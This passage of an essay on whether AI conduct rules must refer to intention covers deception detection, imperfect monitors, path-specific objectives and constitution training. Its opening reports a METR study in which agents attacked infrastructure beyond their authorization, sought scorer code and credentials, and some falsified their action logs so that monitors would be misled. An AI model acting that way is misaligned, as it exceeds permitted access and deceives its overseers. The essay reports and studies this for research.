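| To get the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
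| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to show which reason mattered more, so METR relies on a second classification, of each agent's primary motive. Around 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other runs. METR adds that these motives were often hard to tell apart, and the agents hoped that records of earlier runs would reveal how the scorer worked. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting.

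The behaviour of one leading agent fits the reasons it gave. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run the programs that the agents had to break into, and it sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if the connection was its goal. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

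The written reasoning is more believable because it includes admissions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though the falsifications METR found were only small tests. A monitor that read only the actions would have relied on a partly false record. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that it may be related to OpenAI's efforts to avoid training models on their written reasoning.

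METR acknowledges weaknesses in its analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, produced the classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The other 95% or so of the agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated that model, so METR couldn't question it, and nobody could test whether it would still attack if given a full description of the scorer.

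The evidence that the agents weren't trying to get the flags is strong, because it doesn't depend on the classifications. The claim that they were more interested in the scorer than in other agents' solutions is weaker, because it depends largely on the 60% to 30% split.

### Labels for a detector

METR had no list of the agents' true motives to check those percentages against. Smith and colleagues argue that the same lack makes any detector of deceptive intent hard to evaluate. They define *strategic deception* as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But whether a model is attempting to cause a false belief depends on its beliefs and goals, so to label the examples, researchers already have to know the kind of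 thing the detector is supposed to reveal.

It can be difficult to tell an intention to mislead from a learned habit. For example, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog carries on regardless, it is probably acting from habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything.

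Other cases are ambiguous for different reasons. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said elsewhere may be sincere both times. Similarly, when GPT-4 refused to translate a text after the user added a sentence, it was unclear what the added sentence had changed.

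Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. The label then no longer depends on the model's goals, but it still depends on its beliefs.
- They could take the labels from written reasoning, for as long as that remains reliable.
- They could train a model to deceive, but would still have to find out which motives and beliefs the training had produced.
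- They could collect cases that arise outside constructed tests.
- They could develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on complex ones. This has often succeeded elsewhere in machine learning, but they would need labelled complex cases to confirm it.

Smith and colleagues expect these methods to help, but not to be enough on their own. They also note that researchers can put a model into closely related situations and see how its behaviour changes, as with the dog. So trustworthy labels are still possible on their account, but each one may need a separate investigation.

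The Sokoban probes avoided this difficulty because their labels were moves that anyone could observe. A detector for harmful means would need examples in which the agent used a harm as a means and others in which the harm was a side effect. A designer might first try something harmless, such as the mazes with keys, and label the key a means where it opens a door and a side effect where it only lies on the way to the goal. But the second label is correct only if the model does not pursue useless keys, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes made a detour to fetch one.

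## Whether the rule needs to mention intention

A detector for harmful means would be unnecessary if an agent's intention did not affect whether its action was permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both think that intention generally does not affect this. If they are right, when two agents leave the same trace in the same circumstances, usually either both acted permissibly or neither did.

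### Looking inward

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks whether he may do it. According to double effect, he may drop the bombs if he would intend to destroy the factory, but not if he would intend to kill the children. Thomson finds this answer absurd, because the pilot should decide by looking at the town and the war, not at his own intentions.

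She has argued similarly about a doctor whose dying patient needs a dose of morphine that will also shorten his life. If the injection is right for the patient, it seems strange to withhold it because the only doctor on duty would give it in order to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists facts relevant to this decision, including whether the patient is terminally ill, how urgently he needs relief and whether he or his representative consents. A hospital can record all of these. The encyclopedia adds that carefully dosed opioids rarely hasten death, so an unusually large dose in the log would be a reason to investigate.

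In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon tries to explain why double effect seems right. People can use a moral principle to decide what to do or to criticise how someone else decided, and Scanlon thinks intention matters mainly when they criticise. In his view, Terror Bomber reasons badly because he counts the children's deaths in favour of his plan, but this doesn't make an otherwise permissible raid impermissible.

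Scanlon can still condemn the bombing of a school, because he holds that an attack that kills civilians must bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and that frightening the population doesn't count as one. His rule forbids Terror Bomber's raid in Bratman's version, whatever the pilot intends. In McMahan's version, where both pilots destroy the same military facility, the rule permits both raids or neither.

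### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

A defender of double effect can answer that the pilot is choosing a plan as well as a movement of his hand. He can follow the advice "You may attack the factory, but not in order to kill the children" without first examining himself, by adopting the permitted plan and calling off the raid if the factory turns out to be empty. In *Defending Double Effect* (2011), Ralph Wedgwood also gives intention a smaller role, holding that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if the agent intends its bad effect. On this version, the pilot would still have to think mostly about the town.

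It isn't always absurd for agents to examine their own intentions. A borrower who wonders whether he may promise to repay a loan has to ask whether he intends to repay it, and a trader who places an order has to ask whether she is willing to trade. Scanlon accepts some exceptions like these, where other people are entitled to rely on the agent having a certain intention. But the children in the hospital aren't relying on anything the pilot intends, so these cases don't show that the doctrine of double effect is right about the pilot.

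Intention also matters because it affects what an agent will do next. If the staff move the children to another building, the terror bomber has a reason to follow them. A commander should therefore prefer to send the strategic bomber, even if either pilot would be permitted to carry out today's raid. Scanlon can agree, since the preference is based on the later attack. As with Mill's tyrant, though, someone may have to decide before that attack whether to let the agent continue.

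If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a checker doesn't usually need the agent's plan, but may still need more than the log. Whether a raid was permissible can depend on whether a night attack would have spared the children, and on what the pilot could have known. A checker could settle both questions with a model of the environment and a record of the pilot's information. Anyone deciding whether to use the same agent again would still want to know how it makes decisions.

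If double effect is right, any trace rule gives the wrong verdict on one of McMahan's pilots. Such a rule may still be a useful approximation, depending on how often such cases arise and how bad each kind of error is.

### Turning the ban into a rule on conduct

Suppose a hospital wants to forbid its delivery robot to harm anyone as a means. When a patient falls, an alarm opens the nearest locked door so that staff can reach them. The hospital considers three trace rules:

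- **No injury before the delivery:** ¬injury W delivered
- **No injury at all:** G ¬injury
- **No use of the alarm:** G (injury → G ¬alarm_door), where *alarm_door* means that the robot goes through a door the alarm has opened

A means comes before its end, which is the idea behind the rule about injuries before the delivery. The rule about alarm doors instead stops the robot from benefiting after it has hurt someone. Here are their verdicts on four runs:

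| What the robot does | Is the injury a means? | No injury before the delivery | No injury at all | No use of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks a patient over so that the alarm opens the ward, then delivers | yes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Knocks a patient over while hurrying to an unlocked ward, then delivers | no | forbidden (false alarm) | forbidden (false alarm) | permitted |
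| Delivers, then knocks a patient over while hurrying back | no | permitted | forbidden (false alarm) | permitted |
| Delivers, then knocks a patient over so that the alarm opens the records room, and goes in | yes | permitted (miss) | forbidden | forbidden |
| **Errors** | | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | 2 false alarms | none |

The rule about alarm doors makes no errors here because its author foresaw the trick. It would miss a robot that injures a patient to draw a nurse away from the records room. It would also wrongly flag a robot that knocked someone over by accident and then used the open door to bring urgent medicine.

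These are false alarms only if the hospital's sole aim is to ban harmful means. For a delivery robot, the hospital would probably choose "no injury at all", because a broken hip is just as bad for the patient when it is a side effect of the robot hurrying. The distinction between means and side effects matters more where some harm is unavoidable, as in war or medicine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites rules from customary humanitarian law that regulate conduct in war directly. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to limit civilian deaths, give effective warning unless circumstances don't permit it and, where feasible, move civilians under their control away from military targets. A strategic bomber can give a warning and still destroy the facility, but if a terror bomber gives the same warning, the hospital may be empty when he attacks. The warning rule can therefore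 defeat his plan without anyone knowing what it was, though a surprise attack may fall under the exception.

### The best rule a monitor can check

Suppose the hospital's log records injuries and deliveries but not doors. The four runs then fall into two classes. In two of them an injury comes before a delivery, and in the other two it comes after. Each class contains one run in which the injury is a means and one in which it is a side effect. Any rule this monitor can check has to forbid a whole class or permit it:

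| What the rule forbids | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| neither class | 0 | 2 |
| injury before delivery | 1 | 1 |
| injury after delivery | 1 | 1 |
| both classes | 2 | 0 |

*Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) studies this problem in general. Its algorithm constructs an approximate rule that misses no more violations of the ideal rule than any other approximation would.

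This standard needs some limit on false alarms, because a rule that forbids everything never misses a violation. If the hospital tolerates no false alarms, this monitor has to permit both classes, so it misses both harmful plans. If the hospital tolerates no misses, the monitor has to forbid both classes. A sensor on the doors would do better than either option, because it would put the four runs into separate classes.

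A monitor can also report that it has too little information to decide whether a rule was broken. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* describes an experiment in which an ordinary monitor treated events it couldn't observe as events that hadn't happened. It wrongly reported one property as satisfied and another as violated. Monitors designed for imperfect information avoided both errors because they can return "unknown". The hospital could have someone check the camera footage when its monitor returns "unknown".

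### Legal standards without intent

Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape such laws by letting AI systems act for them, since current systems lack intentions of the human kind. They propose two remedies:

- Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
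- Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

Where the law already demands more, as it does of a trustee managing someone else's money, Ayres and Balkin would keep the higher standard.

They think the usual reason for considering a person's state of mind doesn't apply to a program. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the speaker understood the fear he was causing. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. A program doesn't fear breaking the law, and it has no liberty for the law to protect.

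If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its answers. A user's intention would still count. Ayres and Balkin would treat it as malice if someone wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, and published the result. By the same reasoning, Michael Coscia couldn't have defended himself by saying his trading program had no intentions.

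The presumption about foreseeable consequences removes the distinction that double effect depends on. Both bombers foresee the children's deaths, so both would count as intending them. The presumption would also work badly for spoofing. Anyone can foresee that a program that cancels most of its orders will keep cancelling them, so a court would have to presume that it intends to, however innocent its reasons.

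The standard of reasonableness suits trading programs better, because a court can ask whether the firm tested its program for profits from cancelled orders. Ayres and Balkin cite a US Senate bill of December 2023 that takes a similar approach to securities law. It would remove the need to prove intent but excuse anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that an approach like this underestimates how much of the law on intent already ignores private mental states. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors:

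- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the users are.

For the second factor, they ran 50 trials in which AI agents faced repeated failures. Some agents gave up, but none drifted to a different goal.

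The two proposals disagree less than they first appear to, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs, and both proposals hold people responsible. Gervais and Nay ask for more evidence about how the system behaves. But only their first two factors concern whether it acts purposefully, and even these don't show whether a harm was a means or a side effect. A persistent robot that knocks patients over while hurrying would score as highly on them as one that knocks patients over to set off the alarm. The factor about explanation may still help investigators indirectly. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that can't explain its system, which gives developers a reason to keep the system's plans readable.

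Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set an objective standard by requiring developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers should also design AI agents to obey human laws themselves. Applying the ban on spoofing to such an agent would require some account of what it means for the agent itself to intend to cancel an order, and objective standards for its owner wouldn't provide one.

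### Removing the gain

Designers can train an agent so that a certain kind of influence brings it no reward, instead of judging its conduct afterwards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this method to protect *delicate* parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy for an agent to damage it by influencing it deliberately. Their examples include people's political beliefs and the market price of an asset.

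Let Z be the delicate variable and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, including whatever it gains by changing Z. A *path-specific objective* instead scores the action as

E[U under a, with Z as it would have been under ā]

The agent still gets credit for everything it achieves without going through Z. Any effect it has on Z no longer improves its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

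Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short way, beside a river:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1 | reward 1 |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10 |
| Push the person | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

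An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. Under the path-specific objective, training scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing and then taking the short way now scores 0, so the agent takes the long way, which scores 1.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. The agent may benefit from a harm but has no reason to cause one. The hospital's rule about alarm doors is stricter because it stops the robot from using the door even after an accident.

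The method permits harmful side effects that a ban on harm would forbid. Suppose the agent could squeeze past the person on the short way, but would knock them into the river. Training would still score the plan as if the person stayed on the path, so the short way would be worth 10 and the agent would take it. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect.

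It can also remove the agent's reason to be careful. If the designers add a penalty of 11 for having the person in the river, the agent is still trained as if the person stays on the path, so the penalty never affects its choice. A strategic bomber trained like this would have no reason to wait for the hospital to empty, even if waiting had no drawback for him. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's version of double effect requires him to avoid the deaths if he can.

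Such indifference may be welcome in a system that recommends articles, because designers may not want the system to steer users even towards opinions the designers approve of. Indifference is less attractive where physical safety is at stake and a penalty for injuries is easy to write.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Three versions of the method slowed this change in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still changed, and did so somewhat even when the system chose articles at random.

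The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this can fail when the articles that interest a user most might also radicalise them. A system whose only goal is to interest the user would then radicalise them as a side effect, much as Strategic Bomber kills the children.

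Unlike a study of the order log, the method could remove a trading program's reason to learn spoofing. A firm could train the program as if its own orders had no effect on the price, so a large decoy order would earn nothing in training. The firm would need a good model of the market, because experiments alone generally can't show how the price would have moved over many steps without the program's orders. The result also applies only to a program that has learned to pursue the objective it was trained on. One of the CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead of pursuing the coin.

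### Stating the principle in words

Developers can also write the principle in English and train a language model to follow it. For *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions" of ten ethical principles each. The deontological one, based on duties and prohibitions, forbids intending harm as a means or an end but potentially permits harm as a foreseen side effect. Another of its principles forbids using anyone merely as a means.

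The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small language model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. A larger model criticised and revised the small model's answers to harmful requests using one constitution. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered many topics in some versions and only harassment or only illegal acts in others.

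Del Pinal and colleagues measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 240 test requests, and how often it supported a given ethical theory when asked whether it would make certain statements. Another language model judged the answers:

| Model | Harmful answers | Support for deontology | Support for utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.1% | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological, many topics | 6.3% | 63% | 16% |
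| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Consequentialist, many topics | 7.8% | 13% | 82% |

Training on a narrow topic made the models much safer on other topics too, and changed which ethical theory they supported. Training the deontological model on many topics didn't increase its support for deontology, but greatly reduced its support for utilitarianism.

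None of these figures shows whether a model can tell a harmful means from a side effect. When a user asked how to ruin a colleague's reputation, the revised answer was a refusal under all four constitutions. The deontological critic objected to using the colleague merely as a means, while the consequentialist critic objected to the damage. A request like this doesn't test double effect, because every theory gives the same answer. A suitable test would use pairs of cases with the same harm and benefit, such as the trolley switch and the footbridge, and vary the details so the model couldn't rely on familiar examples.

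A rule written in words also leaves more to interpretation than a formula does. Read literally, the article on double effect forbids a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient's life, because the surgeon intends the damage as a means. A language model may exempt this case, which nobody wants the rule to cover. But the same room for interpretation lets it classify a harm as a side effect because the act already seems acceptable, as Knobe found that people do.

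If the model has to apply the article to its own actions, it also has to examine its own intentions to find out what it may do, which Thomson thought the pilot shouldn't do. A model that is wrong about its own reasons, as Kimi K2.5 seemed to be about its whistleblowing, could apply the article sincerely and still use a harm as a means.
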